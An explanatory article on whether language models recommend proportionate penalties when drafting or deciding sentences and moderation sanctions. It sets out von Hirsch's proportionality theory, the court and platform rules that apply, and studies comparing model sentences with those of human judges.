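# Do language models recommend proportionate sanctions when acting as judges or moderators?

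## What makes a sanction proportionate, and how can that be measured?

A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, such as a prison term, a ban from a website or dismissal from a job. It is proportionate when its severity fits the seriousness of the wrong. Courts have long treated grossly excessive penalties as unfair, and some constitutions forbid them. More recently, researchers have begun to study whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, recommend proportionate sanctions.

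The model receives a description of a case (what the offender did, to whom, and with what intention) and an instruction to choose a penalty. The penalty it returns is usually either a number, such as 18 months in prison, or one item from a list that might run from a warning to a permanent ban. The model generates the penalty the same way it generates any other text, so a second run on the same case can produce a different one.

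*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) used the list format to study GPT-3 and UnifiedQA, which newer models have long since replaced. In its punishment game, a "punisher" chose how to punish someone who had broken an agreement or done unjustified harm. The options were harsh, proportionate or too lenient compared with the harm. In one scenario, a ruler must decide what to do about a knight who broke one of her rules soon after swearing to obey them. Answers are easy to score once the options are labelled, but the labelling is difficult because someone has to know what punishment the offence deserves.

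### An account built on blame

Andrew von Hirsch bases his argument for proportionality in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing* on the idea that punishment conveys blame. A tax and a fine both take money, but only the fine condemns the person who pays it. A heavier penalty conveys more blame, so a court that punishes A more than B treats A's conduct as worse. If their conduct was equally bad, this is unfair to A, however much good the heavier penalty may do. The argument does not require punishment to equal the harm done, and von Hirsch favours substantially lower penalties.

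On this account, the seriousness of a crime depends on the harm done or risked and on how blameworthy the offender was. Criminal law already grades blame by distinguishing intentional from careless conduct. Harm is harder to grade, since a burglary and an assault damage different interests. Von Hirsch proposes comparing harms by how much each typically lowers a victim's standard of living, broadly defined to include more than money, and he would measure the severity of penalties in the same way. In a review of von Hirsch's book *Deserved Criminal Sentences*, Dimock (2017) finds this measure more convincing for penalties than for crimes, because crimes with identifiable human victims are only a fraction of the modern criminal code.

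Von Hirsch then separates two requirements. The first, ordinal proportionality, concerns how sanctions compare with one another. Thorburn's *Proportionate Sentencing and the Rule of Law* lists its three parts, drawing on a book by von Hirsch and the criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth. Parity means that equally serious wrongs receive equally severe sanctions. Rank order means that a more serious wrong receives a more severe sanction. Spacing means that the gap between two sanctions reflects the gap in seriousness between the two wrongs.

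Proportionate penalties need suitable spacing as well as the right ranking. Von Hirsch (1991), in *Proportionality in the Philosophy of Punishment*, imagines a society whose members often steal but are almost never violent, and where theft is punished with a fine. A slightly larger fine for a violent attack would preserve the ranking but violate the spacing requirement, because the penalty for violence must be suitably far above the penalty for theft. The right distance is unsettled, and Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, leaves open whether severity should rise with seriousness linearly or along some other curve.

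Cardinal proportionality concerns the overall severity of the penalty scale. Von Hirsch thinks desert gives much less guidance here, because how much blame a month in prison expresses is partly a matter of convention. A country that cut every sentence by the same fraction might only be changing the convention. But a whole scale can still be too lenient or too harsh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* gives the example of one scale that runs from a $1 fine to a $100 fine and another that runs from 40 to 60 years in prison. Either could rank every crime correctly, but a $100 fine is far too lenient for murder and 40 years in prison is far too harsh for littering. Von Hirsch also argues for keeping overall severity low, because punishment should appeal to the offender's sense of right and wrong, and the harsher it gets, the more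 it becomes a mere threat.

### Where other theories disagree

A graded scale of penalties can rest on deterrence as well as desert. Brooks (2025), in *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, notes that the classic deterrence theorists Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham also scaled penalties to crimes. Bentham reasoned that an offender choosing between two crimes should have an incentive to pick the lesser one.

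The theories disagree about how to sentence two offenders who did the same thing when one is more likely to reoffend. A sentencer who aims at prevention has a reason to hold the riskier offender for longer. Von Hirsch would give both the same sentence. He allows preventive or rehabilitative aims to influence a sentence only if they leave comparative severity roughly unchanged, for instance when choosing between two equally burdensome non-prison penalties.

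Norval Morris and others have defended a compromise called limiting retributivism, in which desert sets only the outer limits of a sentence and the judge may choose within those limits on other grounds, such as risk. McLeod (2023) argues that sentencers should set the upper limit before they consider any future benefit of the penalty, because a judge already thinking about deterrence is tempted to exaggerate what the offender deserves. In practice, this view can differ little from von Hirsch's. Thorburn reports that Ashworth would let judges depart from the proportionate sentence by as much as 15% for reasons other than desert.

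The disagreement matters for testing a model because, if desert fixes only a range, 20 months and 26 months for the same robbery may both be acceptable answers. Berman (2020) observes that theorists also disagree about whether a sanction can be disproportionate because it is too lenient, or only because it is too severe.

All of this concerns criminal courts and may not apply to a content moderator or an employer. Thorburn points out that a parent who punishes a child weighs proportionality alongside many other things from the start, and he reads Ashworth as binding only state judges to the strict principle. Von Hirsch's reasoning seems to apply more widely. In *Principles for choice of sentence*, he extends it to prizes and university grades, arguing that whatever carries praise or blame should follow merit. That argument applies more strongly to a permanent ban for abusive posts, which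 carries blame, than to an order to repay a debt, which mostly does not.

### Four measurable questions

The account can be turned into four questions about a model's answers, which concern level, slope, stability and equality.

Level describes whether the model punishes more or less than a stated benchmark. A systematic tendency in either direction is severity bias. The natural measure is the signed error, which is the model's sanction minus the benchmark, so positive values indicate harshness and negative values indicate leniency. This comparison tests cardinal proportionality. Slope describes whether the sanction rises by appropriate amounts as the wrong gets worse, so it covers both rank order and spacing.

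Parity can fail in two ways, so measuring it requires two questions. A model is inconsistent if it gives different sanctions for the same case when someone runs it again or changes a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the paragraphs. It shows disparity if it punishes one group more than another in cases that are otherwise alike. Testers usually look for disparity with a counterfactual swap, in which they change one detail, such as the defendant's sex, and keep everything else the same. Averaging several runs reduces random variation in the sanctions but does not reduce disparity.

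Which differences count as disparity depends on the purpose of the sanction. Von Hirsch describes two people who commit the same crime, where the one with higher social status gets the lighter sentence. If the aim were to lock up likely reoffenders, the difference might be justifiable, since employment, income and education correlate somewhat with reoffending. It is not justifiable if the aim is to punish according to desert, because social class has no bearing on how grave the crime was. A tester therefore has to choose a theory of punishment to decide which details are irrelevant before running a swap.

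Doing well on one question is weak evidence of doing well on the others. A model that recommended 24 months in every case would be perfectly stable and equal, but it would give a shoplifter the same sentence as a murderer.

### A worked example

Suppose that the reference sentences for three offences are 2, 12 and 60 months, and that two models sentence the same three cases. Signed errors are in brackets.

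| Offence | Reference (months) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 | 4 (+2) | 24 (+22) |
| Middling | 12 | 24 (+12) | 30 (+18) |
| Grave | 60 | 120 (+60) | 36 (−24) |

Model X ranks the offences correctly and matches the reference ratios: the middling offence gets six times the sentence of the minor one, and the grave offence gets five times the sentence of the middling one. But every sentence is double the reference, so halving them all would bring them into line. This severity bias is a fault in cardinal proportionality, which concerns the absolute level of punishment, but only if the reference level is itself defensible. Model X's sentences might faithfully follow the convention of a harsher country.

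Model Y also ranks the offences correctly, but its sanctions are too close together. They increase by factors of only 1.25 and then 1.2 from one offence to the next, compared with 6 and then 5 in the reference. Model Y is far too harsh on the minor offence and far too lenient on the grave one, so scaling all its sanctions by the same factor cannot correct them. If the minor offence is really trivial, the 24 months may well violate cardinal proportionality too.

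One way to measure the compression is to plot the logarithm of the model's sentence against the logarithm of the reference sentence. A straight line with a slope of 1 means that the model preserves the ratios between sentences, even if all its sentences are harsher or more lenient than the reference by the same factor. Model X has a slope of 1. Model Y has a slope of about 0.12, so when the reference sentence doubles, Model Y's sentence increases by only about 9%.

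Averages can hide all this. The mean signed error is +24.7 months for Model X but only +5.3 for Model Y, because Model Y's leniency on the grave offence cancels much of its harshness elsewhere. The gap narrows with mean absolute error, but Model Y's is still lower, at 21.3 months against 24.7 for Model X. A tester who reported either figure alone would conclude that Model Y is the better judge, although it gives the minor offender two years and the grave offender three.

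The table cannot show a parity fault in either model, because each case appears only once. Model X's figure of 24 months for the middling offence would be the same whether it was the average of 18 on one run and 30 on the next, which would be inconsistency, or of 18 for women and 30 for men on the same facts, which would be a disparity.

### What to compare a model with

The example assumed reference sentences, which real cases lack. Von Hirsch says armed robbers deserve substantial punishment, but that judgement doesn't determine whether they should get two years or three. The answer depends on the penalties a jurisdiction has set for other crimes. Bronsther (2019), in *Vague Comparisons and Proportional Sentencing*, attributes the difficulty to vagueness in the comparison between a crime and a punishment. Someone who cannot say whether 24 or 36 months fits a robbery better will usually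 be no surer about 25 or 36. Lacey and Pickard (2015), in *The Chimera of Proportionality*, are more sceptical. They hold that proportionality is a product of politics and institutions, not a relationship that exists naturally between crimes and penalties.

How much this matters depends on the question. Testing stability and equality requires no benchmark, since the tester compares the model's answers only with one another. Testing rank order requires a ranking of the wrongs but no sentence lengths. Even a ranking can be contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's question of whether negligently causing the destruction of a city is worse than intentionally wounding one policeman. Testing spacing requires some idea of how much worse one wrong is than another. Testing level requires the actual number of months, and testers rely most on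 substitutes here.

The obvious substitute is to compare a model's sentences with those that courts impose. A close match shows that the model reproduces what courts do, but not that the courts are right. If courts punish one group too harshly, a model that does the same will score well. Courts also disagree with each other. Von Hirsch cites a survey by Alvar Nelson which found that Swedish courts of appeal revised more than 40% of the appealed district-court sentences in 1985. Appealed cases are not a random sample, so this rate can't be applied to all sentences, but it is a reason not to treat a single court's sentence as the correct one.

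The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* argues that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without first saying what ideal it should move towards. That seems right, at least for level and spacing. The chapter is responding to a contributor named Chiao, who argues that existing practice is the right standard because the realistic alternative to a machine is a human judge, not an ideal one.

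When a panel of judges all sentence the same written case, their answers give a tester a central value and a spread. A model whose answer falls within that spread is hard to call wrong. But the panel can't show that the overall level of punishment is right, because judges from one country follow that country's conventions. They may also agree because of what they learned on the job. Brooks raises this worry about early research on crime seriousness, which drew on judges, police officers and students who would all have known something about how the system worked.

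Official guidelines, such as Minnesota's grid of recommended terms, allow a cleaner test of whether a model follows a stated rule. But the terms they recommend don't purely reflect what offenders deserve. Von Hirsch recounts that Minnesota's drafters claimed to put the seriousness of the current offence first, then prescribed prison for lesser felons with long records to make the guidelines politically acceptable. Guidelines also differ in severity. When von Hirsch wrote his overview, Minnesota's and Oregon's penalties were well below the American norm, so a model that reproduced typical American sentences would have looked harsh against either.

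Public opinion is better evidence of how offences rank in seriousness than of how severely each should be punished. According to research by Robinson and Kurzban, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people from many backgrounds rank cases of physical aggression, theft and deception in exchanges with surprising consistency. They agree even when the cases are as similar as theft from an open garage and theft from a locked house. It is less clear how people would rank other offences, and two people who agree on how serious a burglary is may still want very different sentences for it.

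Von Hirsch treats such findings as signs of a shared sense of blame, but Brooks disputes this inference. People may think that murderers deserve life imprisonment because that is what murderers get in their country. Or they may agree on the penalty for different reasons, such as desert or deterrence. Brooks also points to wide differences by race, gender and socioeconomic background in how people judge the seriousness of crimes, so a survey benchmark depends partly on who answered the survey.

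## Where do language models already influence sanctions, and what rules apply?

A language model can influence a sanction by drafting a decision, by recommending a penalty, or by imposing one with no human involved. These roles overlap in practice. A draft order that contains a penalty is also a recommendation, and a moderator who approves every recommendation has effectively left the decision to the model. Most rules written so far are meant to keep a human in charge of the decision, and far fewer limit how severe the sanction may be.

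### Uses in courts

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 of Learned Hand, a tool that uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to draft orders and write research memos for judges. Riverside County's court is testing it too, under a $10,000 agreement. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that judges were using it mainly for civil cases. The HSJ Chronicle's retelling of the investigation, under the same title, says that the tool also helps with tentative rulings, and that contracts and emails show the courts have discussed or authorised tests in their criminal, family and probate divisions.

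A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge may give the parties before a hearing. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, fears AI-generated tentative rulings could subtly sway judges before they have done their own analysis. The worry would be greater in sentencing, where the draft might contain a figure such as 36 months. Psychologists call such a figure an anchor when seeing it first pulls a person's judgement towards it. If the model tended to be too harsh, judges could give harsher sentences while believing they were deciding for themselves.

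Learned Hand's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, calls the tool a "judicial sous chef" and told KFI AM 640 that judges can check its work against the sources it used. He said that court systems in 10 states already had it, including the Michigan Supreme Court. Checking sources is a good way to catch an invented precedent, but it is less effective against a badly chosen penalty because often no source settles the right number of months.

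In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using a tool that recommended sentences for drug possession and rape. The tool relied on statistics from earlier cases and was not a language model, so it is a precedent for software recommending sentences to judges but not evidence of how a language model would sentence. In its December 2022 opinions on AI, China's Supreme People's Court encouraged courts to use the technology but said that AI may not decide cases in a judge's place and that judges may treat its output only as a reference.

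### Uses by platforms and employers

OpenAI said in 2023 that it used GPT-4 to make content moderation decisions. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had started using language models to give a second opinion on some content before taking enforcement action. Neither statement shows a model choosing the penalty, such as a week's suspension or a permanent ban. But a model that only decides whether a post breaks the rules can still affect the penalty if the platform automatically suspends users after a fixed number of violations.

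The European Commission gives an example of a fully automatic sanction in platform work. An online platform combines students' ratings, lesson completion and punctuality into a score for each self-employed tutor. A score below 4 out of 5 for three weeks in a row triggers a month's suspension, and if the tutor's ratings are still low after a further review, the system permanently deactivates the account. The penalties become more severe, but the system described has no warning stage, and its inputs don't distinguish a tutor who was rude to students from one who was ill. On von Hirsch's account, the two differ in blameworthiness, so a month's suspension can't be right for both, at least if it is meant as a punishment.

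Human involvement can also be nominal. In another of the Commission's examples, a ride-hailing company's system cuts the pay of drivers with low ratings or slow trips. People formally oversee it, but in practice the algorithm sets pay and appeals rarely change anything. Both examples are hypothetical and were written to explain what the law covers. Neither system needs a language model, although one could easily be added to read customers' complaints.

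### Rules that require a human to decide

India's Supreme Court has drafted unusually specific rules. Its *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would let courts use AI for advice on a sentence but not to set it. Regulation 20(1)(c) would bar AI systems from sentencing without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review the output and who keeps the final say. Any output on a sentencing question would be advisory, and the judge would have to evaluate the matter independently. Advice on sentences is not among the permitted uses listed in regulation 19, such as transcription, translation and legal research, so a court would need separate written approval for it.

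The court published the draft on 3 June 2026 and later extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. The Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026) still called the rules a draft in late November. Once adopted, they would not take effect everywhere at once, because the Chief Justice of India would set the start date for the Supreme Court and each High Court's chief justice would set it for the courts below.

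Two of the draft's prohibitions would limit what a sentencing recommendation could be based on. Regulation 20(1)(d) bans using AI to score people's risk, including their risk of reoffending, and 20(1)(f) bans using it to predict the future conduct of accused persons. A model could therefore advise on how serious an offence was, but it could not recommend a longer term on the grounds that the offender seemed likely to reoffend. This fits von Hirsch's theory much better than a preventive one. A human judge could presumably still take that risk into account.

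Regulation 20(1)(e) could be an obstacle to using language models at all, because it bans any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system that may materially affect someone's liberty. The draft counts a system as explainable if it can produce a comprehensible account of the reasoning, factors and weightings behind an output. A language model can produce such an account for almost any output, but the account may not describe how the model reached it. If the courts insist on an accurate account, current language models probably could not advise on prison terms, but the requirement offers little protection if a plausible account is enough.

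Elsewhere the draft is more permissive. It requires the responsible officer to take reasonable care in verifying AI output, but lets the officer skip verification after recording reasons in writing. This exception should not apply to sentencing, because the duty of independent evaluation is on a list of prohibitions that no authority may relax. The officer is accountable for any decision made with AI and may not blame a model's fabrications. The draft's regulation headed "Proportionality" concerns how cautiously courts should use AI in risky tasks, not the proportionality of penalties.

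England and Wales rely on guidance to judges. The version updated in 2025 holds judges personally responsible for material issued in their name and advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis. Ordinary sentencing law still governs the size of a sentence.

A judge who ignored such principles might still be safe from a lawsuit, at least in the United States. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips sued a Nevada state judge, Mari Parlade, alleging that she had relied entirely on AI to issue a ruling in his case. He argued that a decision made without human thought was not a "judicial act" and so was not covered by judicial immunity, which shields judges from being sued over their decisions. A federal court permanently dismissed the case on 12 August 2026.

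The court considered whether the act was a normal judicial function, took place in the judge's chambers and concerned a case before her, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with her in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and Phillips cited no authority for his claim that she had clearly acted without jurisdiction. Michael Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, points out that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that the judge used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* adds that the court did not decide whether such use would be lawful. The ruling therefore does not authorise automated judging, but it means that someone who suspects a model chose their sentence would normally have to appeal against the sentence rather than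 sue the judge.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk tools that include both those that draft decisions and those that recommend them. One drafts the reasoning and outcome of a judgment. Another drafts decisions in small claims, and the Commission considers this drafting too close to the decision itself to qualify for an exemption. A third finds similar past cases and suggests an outcome from them. Software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges is not high-risk. A tool may also fall outside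 the high-risk rules if it only improves the style of a finished judgment, or checks a judge's draft for overlooked factual questions without suggesting the answers.

By this reasoning, Learned Hand would probably be high-risk in a European court, even if every judge rewrote its drafts. That seems sensible given Hochman's worry, because a draft can anchor the judge before any editing starts. A tool that looked for inconsistencies in a court's past sentences might be exempt, since the Commission applies an exception for detecting patterns in past decisions to a similar tool that checks past hiring.

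Point 4(b) covers employment. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems for decisions on "the promotion or termination of work-related contractual relationships" and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The Commission reads "termination" broadly enough to include the tutoring platform's deactivations, because a tutor who can't accept lessons has lost the work regardless of the contract's terms. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft when the legal site datenrecht.ch described them, so details of these examples may change.

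High-risk status brings duties such as human oversight, but it does not limit penalties. The tutoring company would have to ensure that people could oversee and override its system, but the classification would not make a month's suspension too long. The Act does address disparity by requiring providers to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A model that doubled the appropriate sentence for every offender would not have this kind of bias.

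None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). When that timeline was last updated, in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covered quality management.

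For platform workers, the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further than the AI Act by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. The tutoring system as described would break that rule if the directive covered the platform. Having a manager approve every suspension might satisfy the rule, even if the manager never changed how long a suspension lasted.

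### Testing before use

Human review protects people from disproportionate sanctions only if the reviewer can recognise them. A judge who sees one recommendation at a time cannot tell whether the model would have recommended a different sanction on another run, or for a defendant of a different sex. Finding out requires running many cases through the model before using it on real ones.

Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argue that judges' AI options are unsatisfactory and propose a secure sandbox, controlled by the judiciary, for testing frontier models. They open with an experiment by the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court and had it answer the questions the justices had asked. The model sometimes missed the point of a question, but Unikowsky concluded that a "robot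 lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. A convincing oral argument is poor evidence that a model would sentence soundly, so a sandbox would need to include sentencing cases.

India's draft also provides for testing in isolation from a court's live systems and periodic audits to find errors and bias. These checks could reveal inconsistency and disparity, but would not establish the right sentence.

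### Rules that bear on severity

Court rules on using language models contain little about the length of sentences, partly because other law already governs it. Statutes set maximum terms, guidelines recommend ranges and appeal courts correct some errors. These limits apply whether or not a model helped with the draft. They are less useful when a model's influence raises a sentence from 24 months to 30 and both terms are lawful.

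Online platforms have no comparable body of sentencing law, though the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 partly fills the gap. Article 14(4) requires online services to act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" when they enforce their terms of use, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. This requirement applies to the penalty itself, whether a person or an automated system chose it. A permanent ban for a trivial first offence could breach the article even if a human moderator had approved it. The article provides no scale of penalties, so it does not specify how long a suspension for abuse should last.

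Under Article 17 of the Act, a service that restricts a user's content or account because of something the user posted must give a statement of reasons. In it, the service must describe the restriction and, where relevant, its duration, identify the facts and the rule behind it, disclose any use of automated means in reaching the decision, and explain how to challenge it. The service must also explain why the content broke the rule, but it does not have to explain why it chose a 30-day penalty over a seven-day one, which a user would need to know to argue that the sanction was disproportionate.

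Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, including suspensions. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not fully automate them. This requirement applies only to complaints, so a model may impose the original suspension by itself, and a human may never review it if the user doesn't complain. Small companies are generally exempt from this article and from the Act's rules on suspension for misuse.

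The rules in Article 23 come closest to a sentencing guideline. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. They must judge each case individually and consider at least the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, the gravity of the misuse and its consequences, and the user's intention where they can identify it. Gravity and intention correspond closely to von Hirsch's harm and blameworthiness. Platforms must also set out their policy in their terms of use, including how long suspensions last.

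Article 23 does not cover posts that are legal but break a site's own rules. The general duty of proportionality applies to those instead. In the cases Article 23 does cover, a language model that sees only the latest post can't weigh everything the article requires, because it lacks the number of earlier violations and their share of the user's posts. The platform would have to give the model the account's history, or leave the length of the suspension to someone who has it.

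## Are models harsher or more lenient than human judges?

Existing rules rarely limit how severe a sanction may be, so much depends on whether models lean towards harsh or lenient penalties. The evidence on prison terms conflicts. A large comparison with real prison sentences from China reported that models were several times harsher than judges, while two Israeli studies found models close to judges. Both results are weaker than they look. The Chinese figures show that models from 2024 and early 2025 were far too harsh in some cases, probably ones where the court had given a short sentence, but not that they were too harsh on average.

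### The Chinese comparison

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, asked 16 language models to sentence the defendants from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They made many versions of each case by changing details such as the defendant's wealth, mainly to test for bias, and called the resulting dataset JudiFair. Because the cases were real, they could also compare each model's sentence with the court's.

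The models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or medium-sized. Each had instructions to ignore its identity as an AI, act as a judge proficient in Chinese law, and return the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months, with no explanation. The prompt also included the longest fixed prison terms that Chinese law allows, which are 15 years for one crime and 25 for several. Models had to leave the length blank for life imprisonment or death, so those sentences cannot be compared in months.

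Hu and colleagues ran 15 of the models at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. For those 15, the absolute error, which is the gap between the model's sentence and the court's regardless of which was longer, averaged 64.871 months, or nearly five and a half years. The percentage error, which is that gap divided by the court's sentence, averaged 219%. They took the percentage error to mean that the models' decisions were "in general multiple times harsher than the real sentence".

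Every model had large errors. The most accurate, DeepSeek R1-32B Qwen, was off by an average of 46 months and 122%, and the least accurate, LFM 40B, by 111 months and 555%. Leaving out LFM 40B lowers the average percentage error only to about 194%, so the large average error is not due to that model alone.

### What a large percentage error can hide

The signed error shows whether a model is harsher or more lenient than the judge, which neither of these measures does. A small made-up example shows how misleading the percentage error can be as a measure of harshness. All terms are in months.

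| Case | Court | Model | Signed error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 6 | 24 | +18 | 18 | 300% |
| Grave | 120 | 60 | −60 | 60 | 50% |
| Average | 63 | 42 | −21 | 39 | 175% |

The model's sentences are 21 months shorter than the court's on average, even though its average percentage error of 175% makes it look very harsh. The model quadrupled a short sentence, which is an error of 300%. It also halved a long one, which removed far more prison time than the quadrupling added but is an error of only 50%. Signed percentages would still make the model look harsher than the court, because the average of +300% and −50% is +125%.

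This model could be called either lenient or harsh. The two defendants would serve 84 months between them instead of 126, which is more lenient overall, but the minor offender would serve two years instead of six months. A single average error, even a signed one, can't show both effects, so testers should report signed errors separately for short and long sentences.

The percentage errors in JudiFair give some indication of whether the models were too harsh or too lenient. A model cannot give less than zero months, so a sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too long can be wrong by any amount. All 15 models had an average error above 100%, so each must have given some sentences more than twice as long as the court's. Across all the models, the sentences that were too long must have exceeded the court's by at least 219% on average, making them more than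 three times as long. This is strong evidence of harshness in those cases, but those cases could be a minority.

If the courts' sentences averaged less than 32 months, the models must have been harsher than the courts on average. For the models to have been more lenient, their undershoots would have to make up more than half of the 64.871-month error, an average of more than 32 months per case. But a model can't undershoot a sentence by more than its whole length.

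If the courts' sentences averaged much more than that, the models could have been lenient. Suppose courts gave six months in a fifth of the cases and 135 months in the rest, and a model gave 60 months in the first group and half the court's sentence in the second. Its average absolute error would be 64.8 months and its average percentage error 220%, almost exactly the figures Hu and colleagues reported. Yet its sentences would be 43 months shorter than the courts' on average. A model that made every sentence 3.2 times as long as the court's could produce the same two figures if the courts' sentences averaged about 30 months. The two published averages are compatible with either case, but average harshness seems more likely, because the courts' sentences in the lenient example average about nine years, which would be high for an ordinary mix of crimes.

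### The comparison with retired judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, which Oren Gazal of the University of Haifa presented in May 2026, compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and three families of models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) gave the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. One gave only the task, another added worked examples, and a third asked the model to reason step by step.

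The models' sentences varied less than the judges'. All the models were closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges were. The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence and treat the judges' average as a conservative benchmark. They conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

A model can easily come closer to the judges' average sentence than a typical judge does, and this gets easier the more the judges disagree. Suppose three judges give 4, 8 and 12 years for the same crime. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by an average of 2 years and 8 months. A model that gives 9 years differs by only one year, even if it gives 9 years in every case without reading any of them.

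Judges can disagree a great deal. The University of Cambridge describes research by a PhD student, Uhl, on the sentences judges chose for the same theft. The most common choice was a suspended prison sentence, at 54%, while 30% chose community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. With such a wide spread, almost any moderate sentence would be closer to the middle than a typical human's. Severity is also hard to measure in months here, because a fine has no length to average with a prison term.

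A better argument for the researchers' benchmark is that an answer exactly at the judges' average is never further from the right sentence than the judges are on average, wherever the right sentence lies, because judges' errors in opposite directions cancel out. But this isn't true of every answer near the average. If the right sentence in the example were 5 years, the model's answer of 9 would be 4 years too long, while the judges would be off by 3 years and 8 months on average. The researchers say that models which pass the test are closer to "any plausible ground truth", but that is too strong for a model that tends to be harsher or more lenient than the judges.

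Closeness to the average also doesn't show whether a model is harsh or lenient. If the average is 8 years, answers of 7 and 9 years are equally close to it, but the first is lenient and the second is harsh. Signed errors would distinguish them.

The study does rule out very large overshoots like those in JudiFair for these models on these two cases. In the example, a model that tripled the judges' average would answer 24 years, much further from the average than any judge. Two cases can't show much more, and both concerned crimes that usually carry substantial sentences. They don't show how models would sentence shoplifting, where a model could easily be several times too harsh.

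### The pilot with real cases

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study also from the University of Haifa, used real cases instead of fictional ones. The models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts imposed and were consistent across repeated runs and between models. The researchers also found that the models' severity "closely mirrored" the judges'.

The correlation is weak evidence of whether the model is harsher or more lenient than the courts, because it measures only whether the two sets of sentences rise and fall together. A model that doubled every sentence would still correlate perfectly with the courts. The finding on severity matters more, but its value depends on how the researchers compared the model's sentences with the courts'. If they compared only averages, sentences that were too harsh may have cancelled out others that were too lenient. A small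 absolute error and a signed error near zero would together be convincing evidence that the model is about as severe as the courts.

The pilot is also small, and its data are older than its publication date suggests. Its data file, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, is 4.4 kilobytes, which is room for a few hundred short rows at most. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the file in October 2024, so the models they tested must date from then or earlier. That makes them roughly as old as the models in JudiFair, so newer models can't explain why the two studies disagree.

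### Leniency in parole decisions

Some evidence suggests that models are more lenient, although it concerns parole. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared recommendations by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 Israeli cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent crimes. The models agreed with the human decision in 56% to 68% of cases, while a coin toss would agree in about half. The researchers found a "consistent rehabilitative bias", which presumably means that the models favoured release more often than the judges did.

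For yes-or-no decisions, counting the disagreements in each direction serves the same purpose as a signed error. A model that agreed with the judges in 60% of the 150 cases would disagree with them in the other 60. If it released 30 prisoners whom the judges kept in prison and kept 30 whom they released, it would be inaccurate but no more lenient than the judges. If those numbers were 50 and 10, it would clearly lean towards release.

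A model that strongly favors granting parole could still consistently recommend long prison terms. Parole decisions come after a court has set the punishment, and they depend largely on whether the prisoner has changed and is safe to release.

### Why the results might differ

The mix of offences is probably part of the explanation. A sentence that is 20 months too long is wrong by 333% if the court gave six months, but by 11% if it gave 15 years. Like the rape and violence cases, the cases in an earlier Israeli study, *AI in terrorism sentencing* (2024), involved serious crimes, in this instance terrorism-related attempted murder. Its predictions were close to the sentences of civilian and military courts, although they didn't account well for the details of individual cases. If models are harsh mainly towards minor offenders, studies of serious crimes won't show it. But the mix of offences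 can't be the whole explanation, because an average absolute error of more than five years is large even for serious crimes.

Chinese sentencing also depends on rules that a model may not know. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a man named Deng who obtained 50,000 yuan in Hunan province by falsely claiming to own timber. The national statute allows up to three years in prison for fraud involving a "large" amount and three to ten years for a "huge" one. Hunan's own implementing rules set the threshold between the two, and they class 50,000 yuan as huge. A model that did not know this could start from the wrong range, which could make it too lenient as easily as too harsh.

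Deng received three years, the bottom of the range, because he had confessed and his victim had forgiven him. Under the JudiFair prompt, models had to treat any sentencing factor it did not mention, such as surrender or remorse, as nonexistent. If a case description left out a confession that the court knew about, that omission would make the model's sentence look harsh compared with the court's. Hu and colleagues could check for this by comparing errors in cases with and without the mitigating facts in the description.

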